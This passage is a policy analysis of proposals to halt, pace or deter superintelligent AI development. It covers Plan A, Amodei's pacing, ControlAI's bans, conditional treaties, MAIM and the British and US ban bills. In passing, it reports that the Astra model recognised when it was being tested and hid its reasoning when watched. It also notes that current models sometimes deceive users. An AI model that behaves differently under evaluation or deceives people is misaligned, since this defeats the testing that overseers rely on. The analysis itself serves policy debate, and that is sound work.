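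According to a passage quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040*, even a well-run Plan S could plausibly collapse "within a decade or so into another dangerous race". Alexander cites the nuclear agreement with Iran, which lasted barely two years, and the START treaties between the United States and Russia, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026. These precedents are less discouraging than he suggests, because the START treaties lasted about three decades, roughly three times as long as Plan A would need.

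One of the plan's authors estimates a 35–40% risk that the deal will dissolve or become badly impaired within five years, with the two outcomes about equally likely. He stresses that this estimate is very uncertain. If the risk stayed the same for the next five years, the deal would have only about a 40% chance of lasting all ten years in good order. He hopes that better AIs would help to stabilise the deal, but concedes that they could also destabilise it.

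Because the deal might collapse, Alexander wants to use whatever time it provides. If it collapsed after three years, researchers would have had much more help from better AIs under Plan A than under Plan S. He also argues against waiting too long because a hidden project might eventually succeed, although he says this would take more than a decade, and because better chips and algorithms would gradually make dangerous AI possible on hardware small enough to hide.

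*A short summary of AI 2040* reports that Larsen, in the supplement on the plan's assumptions, says the case for building more data centres depends on three conditions. Scaling up quickly must bring large benefits, for example because secret projects are a serious threat. Inspectors must be able to verify reliably what happens inside the data centres. And the threat to destroy the data centres must be reliable. The case fails if any of these is false, so Davidson's doubts about the third are enough to undermine it by the plan's own standard.

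Another advantage of Plan S is its simpler rule that governments would have to refuse new training until nearly everyone agreed it was safe. Under Plan A, they would have to decide repeatedly whether a somewhat better model was safe enough, while companies and voters waited for the benefits. One of Plan A's authors accepts that a catastrophe caused by raising the ceiling too fast is more likely under that plan. Of the problems it considered, the group worries most about a harmful AI getting past all the safeguards.

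Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt Plan A, and compares it to playing Russian roulette with everyone. That seems optimistic given the estimate that the deal has nearly a one in five chance of dissolving within five years. Kokotajlo believes the present race is more likely than not to end with AIs turning on people. If the same were true of a renewed race, the deal's collapse alone would account for more than half of his 15%, and the remainder would have to cover every other way the plan could fail over a decade. The two estimates are consistent only if the countries nearly always manage to destroy the data centres, or if most of the failures are mild.

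Kokotajlo also says that if alignment remained unsolved, the pause at expert level could continue indefinitely. Waiting would be right, but Plan A would then depend on a lasting deal, as Plan S does, but with far more chips in the world and AIs much closer to superintelligence.

### Good leaders and fast progress

Plan A requires American leaders to put the deal ahead of party politics and their own power, and their successors to do the same after the 2032 and 2036 elections. They would have to let Chinese auditors into American data centres, give away the country's lead, and build its most valuable industry within reach of the Chinese army. The AI Futures Project expects strong opposition from the leading AI companies, which would lose the most power. One critic thinks the plan makes sense only if governance goes surprisingly well.

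Plan A doesn't claim that such leaders are likely. It asks critics to compare it with other existing plans instead of a "hazy but pleasant fantasy" in which nobody faces hard choices. Alexander says that Kokotajlo sees the plan as a minimum standard, so that when a politician proposes a retraining programme or a ban on data centres, voters can ask whether it leads to anything as good. Alexander also borrows the economist Milton Friedman's argument that real political change happens in a crisis and is shaped by whoever has a plausible plan ready.

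These are good reasons to write the plan down, but they don't make a president more likely to follow it for more than a decade. In the story, the later political will comes from trustworthy AI advisers, who help voters and politicians foresee the results of their choices. They might, but most of those advisers appear after the hardest decision, which is making the deal.

Kokotajlo has since moved towards a less demanding plan, parts of which an ordinary government might be able to carry out. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same, since Chinese developers rely heavily on American progress. In the meantime, he would limit the share of computing capacity that companies can use for research, perhaps to 20%, and protect whistleblowers.

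Other critics doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen. If AI research is about to slow down by itself, the deal would be expensive and would delay useful technology for no benefit. Mowshowitz agrees that people who believe this should oppose the plan, though he thinks they are wrong. Alexander also concedes that if the world is heading only for a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is "wrong about everything" and the plan hardly matters.

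The AI Futures Project thinks companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, which is earlier than in the story. He points to the rapid growth in the length of the programming tasks that AI agents can complete, and to the companies' revenues. He says OpenAI's revenue has tripled every year for about a decade. If that continued, by the early 2030s it would reach the level he associates with AGI. Revenue is an indirect measure, since a company can sell a lot of useful software without coming close to automating research. Kokotajlo also admits that such trends may slow.

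If AI progresses slowly, the plan would do less harm than the critics suggest. In the story, the president proposes the deal only after AI has alarmed the government and dominated an election, so without those shocks there might never be a deal. A ceiling on capability would also barely affect companies that couldn't reach it. The pause, the publication rule and the data centres in Mongolia would still be expensive mistakes, but governments can prepare for the deal without committing to any of them. Kokotajlo estimates that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add at most 1% to the price of a new data centre.

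## The case for slowing, conditional treaties or deterrence

Many people who share the roadmaps' fear of superintelligence would begin with something other than a halt. Some would slow the leading companies, some would stop a project only after auditors judged it too risky, and some would rely on rival states to threaten each other. Others doubt that superintelligence is near enough to justify any of this.

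### Pacing the frontier

The idea of "pacing" spread through a letter that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed in July 2026. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools. They did not call for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Their request resembles MIRI's off switch proposal, but does not ask governments to use the switch yet.

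Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he called for slower progress but added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thinks a pause made little sense when campaigners proposed one in 2023, because models were too weak to act coherently on their own or to deceive people much. Studying them to make later systems safe would have been like studying bacteria to learn human psychology. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave them even a year or two more before AI reached critical capabilities.

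This is a serious argument against stopping early. If Amodei is right, MAGIC's scientists might have spent years studying GPT-4-level models and learned little, because the models were too weak.

His plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. The steps need not happen in strict order.

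In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first, he expects great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. The last reason contradicts the roadmaps most directly, because they assume superintelligence would endanger everyone no matter who built it. Amodei thinks the risk depends heavily on how carefully developers train a system, how well they can see inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong.

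Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei never explains why he believes this. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe development was impossible, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would find out in time. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. If so, Amodei's real disagreement with the roadmaps is about China, and if not, he needs a much better case that the technology is safe.

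### How much time pacing would buy

Amodei's November essay outlines legislation. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Regulators could also block training or deployment when a model passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers such thresholds to compute caps but proposes no values for them.

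Anthropic is trying a shorter wait of 14 days, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. It also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed evolving limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, which is similar to Plan A's rising ceiling.

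These delays are small compared with the year or two that Amodei wants. Even if each 90-day wait delayed the next model by the full 90 days, it would take four generations of models to add up to a year, or 26 generations with 14-day waits. The real delay would be shorter, because the company's researchers could keep working with older models during each wait. For now, Anthropic is mostly testing whether such limits can work.

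Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because American companies usually match one another within a few months, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A slowdown of a year or two would outlast that lead, so American companies would probably lose it if only they slowed down. Amodei hopes to avoid this by restricting China's access to chips, protecting models from theft, and preventing "distillation", in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he insists a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is safer than Amodei does, which would leave more room for a slowdown.

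Competition between domestic companies is also a problem. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) argues that whenever one company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win its customers, investors and researchers. Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% on the day it announced the delay, which is slight evidence to the contrary. But Anthropic had been public for less than two weeks, and a share price is a poor guide to how much a year-long delay would hurt it.

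Any agreement among companies would also need a way to catch cheating, and Amodei relies on the embedded evaluators for this. Anthropic and OpenAI have both let evaluators in, but Mowshowitz reports that neither has given them the full access of an employee, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. These limits are a bad sign for the verification system because they come from its first two participants, both of which volunteered.

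### Slowing now to be able to stop later

Christiano also wants to slow down, for a different reason. He worries that companies will try to slow down in the middle of an intelligence explosion and find that they can't. If a company built very powerful AI and then held it back for safety reasons, he thinks there is a good chance that someone would steal or leak the system or the techniques for building it. Risk assessment methods are probably also too immature for anyone to notice problems in time. So Christiano would probably slow down now, until companies and governments have the security, governance and risk management to stop later, when it matters most.

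Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises the proposal as a pause in frontier algorithmic progress until security and alignment are ready. This is much closer to the roadmaps than Amodei's plan is, but it rejects the assumption behind the off switch that governments could let development continue while they built the means to stop it. An off switch is of little use if thieves can take the technology beyond its reach. The pause might also end sooner than ControlAI's 20 years, since companies already know a good deal about protecting computers and would need less new science to do it.

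Davidson would do nearly the opposite of Christiano and restrict hardware while methods slowly improved, because he worries that the chips built up under Plan A would make a sudden intelligence explosion faster. Christiano's version guards instead against leaks, since a better training method might be small enough to email and would be much easier to smuggle out than a data centre. Its disadvantage is that governments would have to police research, and the rules for doing so are also the least developed part of MIRI's draft.

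### ControlAI's reply

Miotti rejected pacing soon after Amodei's first essay. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he wrote that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat at hand". He argues that companies would still build the same uncontrollable system, only later, so he wants governments to prohibit it.

"Nothing" is too strong, because if researchers ever learn how to control AI, extra time makes it more likely that they do so before they need to. Miotti is more convincing about what happens if they don't. A waiting period ends whether or not anyone has used it well, and a company that obeyed every one of Amodei's delays could still build superintelligence without knowing how to control it.

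His colleague Alex Amadori had criticized an essay Amodei published in June on related grounds, arguing that governments must restrict the development of powerful AI, not just its deployment. This objection also applies to the 60-to-90-day wait, which starts after the company has trained the model. Amodei's capability thresholds are a better answer, since regulators could use them to block training. If regulators kept blocking it for as long as safety lagged behind, their policy would amount to a halt. The remaining difference would be that ControlAI wants legislators to decide on a halt in advance, while Amodei would leave the decision to an agency under pressure from the world's richest companies.

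Miotti has also moved a little towards his opponents. He now says an international ban "does not mean a global regulator". He proposes a coalition of strong countries that ban superintelligence at home, make bilateral agreements, and back them with deterrence and control of the chip supply.

### A halt that depends on audits

Other proposals would make the halt conditional. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed treaty proposals published since 2023 and used them to design a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Countries would set a compute threshold above which auditors would examine a developer's models, information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

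Governments would have to agree on much less under this treaty than under MIRI's. A government that thinks superintelligence is decades away could sign it and expect no pause, while a more worried one could expect a pause soon. They would only have to agree on who would judge the evidence. Institutes in several countries already test models, so governments could start with those.

They would still have to choose a threshold. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would start regulation at between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Some add higher tiers. Tolga Bilge, who also worked on *A Narrow Path*, proposed that only a joint laboratory should train models above 10²³ FLOP, and that nobody should train any above 2.5×10²⁵. These limits would have allowed the laboratory to build GPT-4 but not Grok 4.

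The conditional treaty wouldn't require governments to forbid dangerous systems before anyone builds them, so it depends on auditors who can recognise the danger. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard. Small changes in a test's wording can significantly alter a model's score, nobody can list all the dangerous abilities in advance, and Britain's AI institute has said that its evaluations can't certify a system as safe. They also discuss the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model that fails a test of some dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous, because answering questions about biology is much easier than helping a novice make a weapon. Righetti therefore wants tests that would plainly justify a pause, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with the model's help.

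Even reassuring test results have become less reliable. According to Rodriguez, testers of OpenAI's Astra model found that it could tell around half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that people were reading it. A low score may therefore mean only that the model recognised the test. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it.

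A treaty would have to specify what happens when auditors are uncertain, as in this case. If they had to let the company continue, the treaty would have permitted the release of Astra. Miotti's rule that developers must prove safety would instead require auditors to stop the company. That rule might stop most of the leading companies, turning the treaty into a halt that governments hadn't realised they were signing. It is the safer rule, but it would make the treaty much less appealing to governments that don't want a halt.

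The Centre for International Governance Innovation recommends a framework convention, which would put off this argument. Such a convention commits countries to shared aims and a process, and leaves detailed obligations to later protocols. The Centre's plan describes risk levels in words instead of FLOP, so governments could join before agreeing on numbers. Its advantage over the roadmaps is wide early membership. Countries that might never sign a ban could help write the rules, and an alarming discovery could lead to a new protocol without a new treaty organisation.

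The speed of this approach varies widely. Governments agreed a framework convention on the ozone layer in 1985 and followed it two years later with the Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals responsible. They signed the climate convention in 1992, but the Kyoto Protocol didn't take effect until 2005. Ozone was the easier problem because few companies made the chemicals and substitutes were on the way. AI also has few leading developers, but governments can't offer them a substitute for superintelligence that they would value as much. If the roadmaps' estimates are right, an AI protocol that took 13 years would probably come too late.

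### Deterrence instead of agreement

Jeremie Harris, who co-founded the security firm Gladstone AI, thinks any formal treaty has no chance because the US Senate would have to ratify it. In Shapira's interview *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Harris and his brother Edouard predicted that Trump and Xi would negotiate only after an AI disaster that kills many people. They want the United States to have the tools to enforce a deal ready by then.

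Force plays a more systematic role in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang. The paper describes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which no country dares to race for superintelligence because its rivals would sabotage the attempt.

If the United States were close to building AI that could improve itself, China would have reason to interfere. The project's success might leave China at America's mercy, and if the Americans lost control of the AI, China would suffer with everyone else. China could begin by spying, then quietly corrupt a training run, then launch a cyberattack on the data centre's power or cooling, and finally fire missiles at it. Large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend. American leaders who understood this would expect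 to gain little from racing, and China's leaders would have the same reason for restraint.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang distrust moratoria because armed forces want many of the capabilities that would trigger one, such as hacking. They also think that without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret, and that countries will break a treaty that has no force behind it. They therefore argue that restraint doesn't have to wait for an agreement. In their view, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is already the default between great powers, and governments should make it more stable by explaining in advance how they would respond to a violation and by building data centres far from cities. They would also keep chips and model weights away from terrorists.

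MAIM's threat is more believable than Plan A's in one way. Under Plan A, China would have to destroy its own data centres along with America's, whereas under MAIM it would attack only its rival's, though it would have to weigh the risk of war. But it would be hard to know when to attack. AI's share of Anthropic's research grew over several months, with no obvious day on which a foreign government should have intervened. A government that attacked early would hit an ordinary company, but if it waited too long, the methods or the weights might already be elsewhere.

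Events in 2026 give some reason to doubt that MAIM already works. Amodei says self-improvement has begun across the industry, so the threat of sabotage has apparently not deterred the companies. In September, the White House's response to China included a hotline for reporting incidents. This evidence is not decisive, because outsiders would find good sabotage hard to detect, and the companies may still be far from the point at which China would take serious risks to stop them.

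Deterrence might work better with an agreement. MIRI's draft also allows for sabotage and air strikes, but it ties them to training limits that governments know in advance. A state that had accepted such a limit would know what its rival wouldn't tolerate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang may be right that a treaty needs force behind it, but they don't show that force would be enough on its own.

### Doubts about superintelligence itself

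In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise that the other proposals share. They argue that people should think of AI as they think of electricity or the internet. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to change the world over decades, through institutions that people control, without a sudden break.

Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about the difference between inventing something and using it. Factories took about 40 years to benefit much from electricity, because their owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, courts and power companies to adopt AI slowly too, especially where mistakes could do serious harm. They also distinguish capability from power. A system may be very good at many tasks and still have little power if people limit its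 permissions, monitor it and can shut it off, as they already do with other software.

They consider a catastrophe from misaligned AI speculative, and they would prepare for ordinary harms by making society more resilient, through better computer security, stronger defences against pandemics, and regulators who know what companies are doing. They argue that restrictions meant to keep AI in a few hands are hard to enforce, concentrate power, and create single points of failure. MAGIC is the clearest example of the dangers they describe. A halt based on a mistaken belief in superintelligence would delay useful technology and leave a powerful system of surveillance in place.

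In late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an article with Kokotajlo and others from the AI Futures Project. They agreed that AI would not be a normal technology if it could soon replace people across nearly all cognitive work, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. They still disagreed, mainly about whether such AI was likely to arrive soon.

Evidence from 2026 counts against the normal-technology view in one important respect. AI companies have adopted AI very quickly, so slow adoption in places like hospitals wouldn't prevent an intelligence explosion inside one of these companies. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to ABC News, METR's researchers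 believed that help from AI explained much of the difference.

But Narayanan and Kapoor would expect AI to do best on well-specified tasks. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were much better at engineering than at reaching sound conclusions. Christiano finds mathematics more alarming. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his claim that AI produced more mathematical advances in October than the previous decade had. He thinks machine learning could see similar gains, though he concedes that it is messier than mathematics and more limited by shortages of computing capacity.

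The break-in at Hugging Face fits both views. Nobody was hurt, the damage was small, and the companies investigated and changed their practices, roughly as a resilient society should respond to a new hazard. Amodei draws the opposite lesson, because a group of agents with the same motives and greater abilities might have caused a catastrophe. Resilience depends on surviving the early accidents. If capabilities grow slowly, there should be many small accidents to learn from, and a halt would sacrifice a great deal for little extra safety, but there may be few such accidents if capabilities grow as fast as Christiano fears.

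### The facts in dispute

Some of these disagreements are about values, such as how much surveillance people should accept to avoid an uncertain disaster, but most are about facts. Miotti expects national bans to start an international movement, while Amodei expects restraint by democracies alone to help their rivals. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that the United States and China would each keep a promise the other couldn't verify, but MIRI thinks inspectors could verify compliance well enough.

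Narayanan and Kapoor think there are decades to adapt. ControlAI designed its plan for the possibility of having as few as three years, counting from 2024, and Christiano would start slowing down now. There is also no agreement on whether anyone could show that a more powerful system is safe to build. Amodei's plan requires such a demonstration within a year or two of extra time, a conditional treaty requires one at every audit, and the roadmaps require one before a halt can end without starting another race.

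## Whether national bans can come first

ControlAI wants a country to ban superintelligence at home and then lead others into an international ban. Its *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents domestic legislation as "a first step toward an international agreement". Legislators introduced bills of this kind in Britain and the United States in September 2026. By early December, neither bill had become law or had its government's support.

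### What a country gains and loses by going first

A government that has already banned superintelligence at home can ask others to do the same without seeming to want only to hold them back. It also has a law that other parliaments can copy, with a definition, penalties and inspections that its officials have tested. Its AI companies have a commercial reason to want their foreign rivals banned from building superintelligence too.

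National bans have come before international treaties in other fields. The United States banned ozone-destroying chemicals in most aerosol sprays in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol, and American manufacturers later supported international limits. Belgium became the first country to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1995, and more than 120 countries signed a treaty against them less than three years later.

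The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, but it was still worth having because each country that stopped laying mines made some people safer. A superintelligence ban that covered 120 countries but not the United States and China would achieve much less, because the leading developers are in those two countries.

The usual objection to going first is that a country gives up its lead and its bargaining power. Scher and colleagues put the US lead at about six months. If the United States had already stopped, it could no longer offer to stop in exchange for a promise from China. One commenter on an AI Futures Project post about slowing AI wrote that the post's line of thought "virtually hands the keys to the kingdom to China".

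A country could limit the loss by making its ban depend on what others do, as Aguirre would. ControlAI's British draft has no such condition, and the sponsors' summary of the American bill doesn't mention one. The United States would also keep some bargaining power through its influence over the supply of chips. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks stronger export controls would help the United States if it ever sought an AI treaty with China.

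Britain has less to lose from a ban because its most important AI developer, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company, and most of the other leading developers are American or Chinese. For the same reason, a British ban would put little pressure on anyone else. Generally, the countries with the least to lose by going first also have the least influence over the rest. The journalist Tom Ough, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026), thinks Britain could gain influence by greatly expanding its data centres and building on AI models that anyone can download. This is nearly the opposite of what ControlAI advises.

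### Persuading legislators one by one

ControlAI calls its method the Direct Institutional Plan. Its staff start by briefing legislators individually, because the organisation believes that most have never heard of superintelligence or its risks. They then ask legislators to support the campaign publicly and help willing ones introduce legislation. ControlAI also encourages voters to write to their representatives.

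ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* reports that the organisation has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany since November 2024, as well as the British prime minister's office. ControlAI claims the support of more than 125 lawmakers in Britain and more than 30 in Canada, where a campaign among legislators began in June 2026. All these totals are the organisation's own. Dividing supporters by briefings wouldn't give a success rate, because the briefings took place in four countries and some supporters may have signed without being briefed.

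The 125 British supporters haven't necessarily endorsed a ban either. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and one of the supporters, says the group recognises superintelligence as a security threat and supports binding regulation of the most powerful AI. A government could meet that demand for regulation with licences or compulsory testing. Several of the best-known supporters are peers, and even if all 125 were MPs, they would make up less than a fifth of the House of Commons.

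A letter of 11 September 2026 is better evidence of support for a ban, because its signatories asked for one and gave their names. *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that they included 15 former ministers, a former head of the civil service, and politicians from the Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National parties. They asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support Sobel's bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement in 2027.

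This is a considerable achievement for an advocacy group in under two years. But signing a letter commits a backbencher or a former minister to very little. A serving minister who agreed with it would have to draft the rules, answer to the companies and explain the policy to the US government.

### The British draft

Sobel had been pressing for legislation for some time. In December 2025, he complained in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* that Labour had promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, but more than a year later the government had not introduced a bill. He also proposed an amendment to give Britain an AI "kill switch". According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the amendment could have put a definition of superintelligence into law for the first time.

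On 8 September 2026, he introduced a full bill, which ControlAI had drafted with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. The published draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines and bans superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage national security because it can overpower or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This definition is as hard to test safely as MIRI's, so most of the draft deals with earlier warning signs.

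Suppose a company in London trains a model that is much better than its last one at breaking into computers without human help. The draft treats this skill as one of four signs of approaching superintelligence, along with manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. A court would presume that the company had run a substantial risk of developing superintelligence or helping someone else to do so. If the company had also ignored precautions set by the Home Secretary, the court would treat it as reckless unless it produced evidence to the contrary. Executives could go to prison for life, and the court would order the model destroyed.

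The draft would restrict much more than superintelligence. A model that gets better at programming generally gets better at hacking too, and developers would have to manage any ability that might carry over into one of the four skills. The Home Secretary would have to explain to Parliament why the precautions go no further than necessary, but the leading companies would probably still have to change how they train nearly every new general-purpose model. The prohibition also binds the Crown, so it would apparently stop the armed forces from building better AI for autonomous hacking.

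The draft's rule on AI that does AI research is clearer than the one in *A Narrow Path*, which depended on what counted as a "major" role. The draft would prohibit AI research in which an AI system shapes the aims or methods, unless a person approves them before each material stage. An engineer could therefore ask a coding assistant for a function without committing a crime. Companies that let AI lead projects would have to show that people had approved its plans beforehand, and lawyers would probably dispute what counts as a material stage.

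The draft needs work before another country could use it as a model law. For example, the clause that sets the penalty for ignoring the Home Secretary's precautions mistakenly cites a subsection that contains no offence. Parliamentary drafters could correct this easily.

Companies that leave would be harder to deal with. The draft law applies only if a substantial part of the work takes place in the United Kingdom, so DeepMind could avoid it by moving a whole project to California. To link the national law to an international one, the draft would require the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide ban, hold or co-host ministerial meetings twice a year and report to Parliament on the negotiations. These duties would keep the subject on the agenda, but a minister could hold every meeting without reaching an agreement.

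### The British government's answer

The government turned the bill down on the day Sobel introduced it. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that ministers were exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. Without government support, the bill had little chance. It was a private member's bill, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that these very rarely become law because they get little parliamentary time. The bill's second reading, the first full debate on its principles, was due on 13 November. A few days after that date, Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, reported that Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, would open a separate debate on the subject.

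Burnham changed his tone later in the autumn, telling a committee of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" and that systems able to build better versions of themselves had come much closer. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 10 Downing Street promised a new cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, and called for international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI systems. Burnham wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at its summit in November 2027.

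If the G20 enforced that principle, it would rule out much of what Sobel's bill would ban. But Burnham's four proposed guardrails are much weaker: AI that does what people want and that people can correct, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and protection against misuse. He has asked the companies to be transparent and responsible, and has not proposed making superintelligence a crime.

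ControlAI had briefed Burnham's office, but that alone doesn't seem to have changed his mind. Ough credits the change to a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and a warning letter from the government's AI Security Institute. Burnham told the MPs that AI tools had helped the attackers. Legislators who already knew about superintelligence may have made it easier for him to respond, but the timing suggests that events and his own officials did more than the campaign.

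Burnham also skips a step in ControlAI's sequence by seeking an international agreement before Britain has bound its own companies. Agreement is difficult in the G20 because it works by consensus and includes the United States. President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

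### The Sanders–Casar bill

Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on 23 September, and Greg Casar introduced it in the House a day later. The table compares it with ControlAI's British draft. The American column is based on the sponsors' summary, Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026), and The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026).

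| | ControlAI's British draft | Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|
| Pause on other advanced AI | None, though ministers could order companies to stop particular work | Systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, until a new department is ready |
| Who enforces it | The Home Secretary | A cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| Longest prison sentence | Life | 20 years |
| Penalty for companies | Up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater | Loss of the federal charter they would need to operate |
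| Duty abroad | Seek a worldwide ban | Seek agreements, and use measures such as export controls |

Accounts of the bill differ on how capable an AI must be to count as superintelligence. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, include AI that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The wording quoted by Common Dreams includes only AI that exceeds people. Under the first wording, the permanent ban would cover AGI, and a company could break the law by building a system only about as capable as its staff. Companies could still build AI up to roughly human level under the second. Congress would have to settle this before other countries could copy the definition.

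The pause would have more effect at first than the permanent ban. Its threshold is half the computation used to train GPT-4, which is ten times MIRI's limit and a hundredth of Aguirre's. While the pause lasted, companies could not train or modify the systems it covered, or deploy any they had not already released. Casar told reporters that "no one is coming to take away your ChatGPT", and existing services could presumably continue. But if the final text made no exception for repairs, OpenAI might be unable to retrain ChatGPT to fix a dangerous fault.

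The pause would last until the new department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. A president who wanted development to resume would therefore have a reason to set the department up quickly, while senators who liked the pause could prolong it by delaying appointments. The government would start from very little. The American institute that tests AI has a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press.

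Casar says the bill would also ban AI that builds AI, helps to design nuclear or biological weapons, tries to escape human oversight or deceives people. Today's models sometimes deceive users, so a strict regulator might find that many already violate the ban. Sanders and Casar's summary gives the department the more practical task of supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities in such cases.

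Sanders does not insist that a national ban come first. When he announced the bill, he also urged Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI, as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had negotiated over nuclear weapons. This is a stronger plan than going first and hoping other countries follow, because each country could make its restrictions depend on the other's.

### The president and the new Congress

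Trump rejects any such restraint. The day before Sanders announced the bill, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would not stifle the growth of something bigger than the industrial revolution. His Executive Order 14409 rules out compulsory licences for new models, so it would conflict with the bill's requirement for federal approval before release. On 29 September, he signed a White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

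The midterm elections in November 2026 changed Congress but not the president. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The existing bill lapses when the old Congress ends. Sanders, who called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech on 2 December, plans to revive it in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

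If every Democrat voted for the bill, the House could pass it with about 40 votes to spare. In the Senate, the sponsors would also need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes required to end debate. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need 67 senators and 290 representatives to override him, including 11 Republicans in the Senate and as many as 31 in the House.

Many Democrats would probably vote against a ban, so the real gap is larger. Wiblin names three Republican senators who have led efforts to act on AI, Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn, and guesses that many more are quietly sympathetic. But a senator can support Hawley's 2025 bill and still oppose a ban. The bill would require companies to submit their most powerful models for federal testing and would fine those that refuse at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation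 Act of 2025* (2025).

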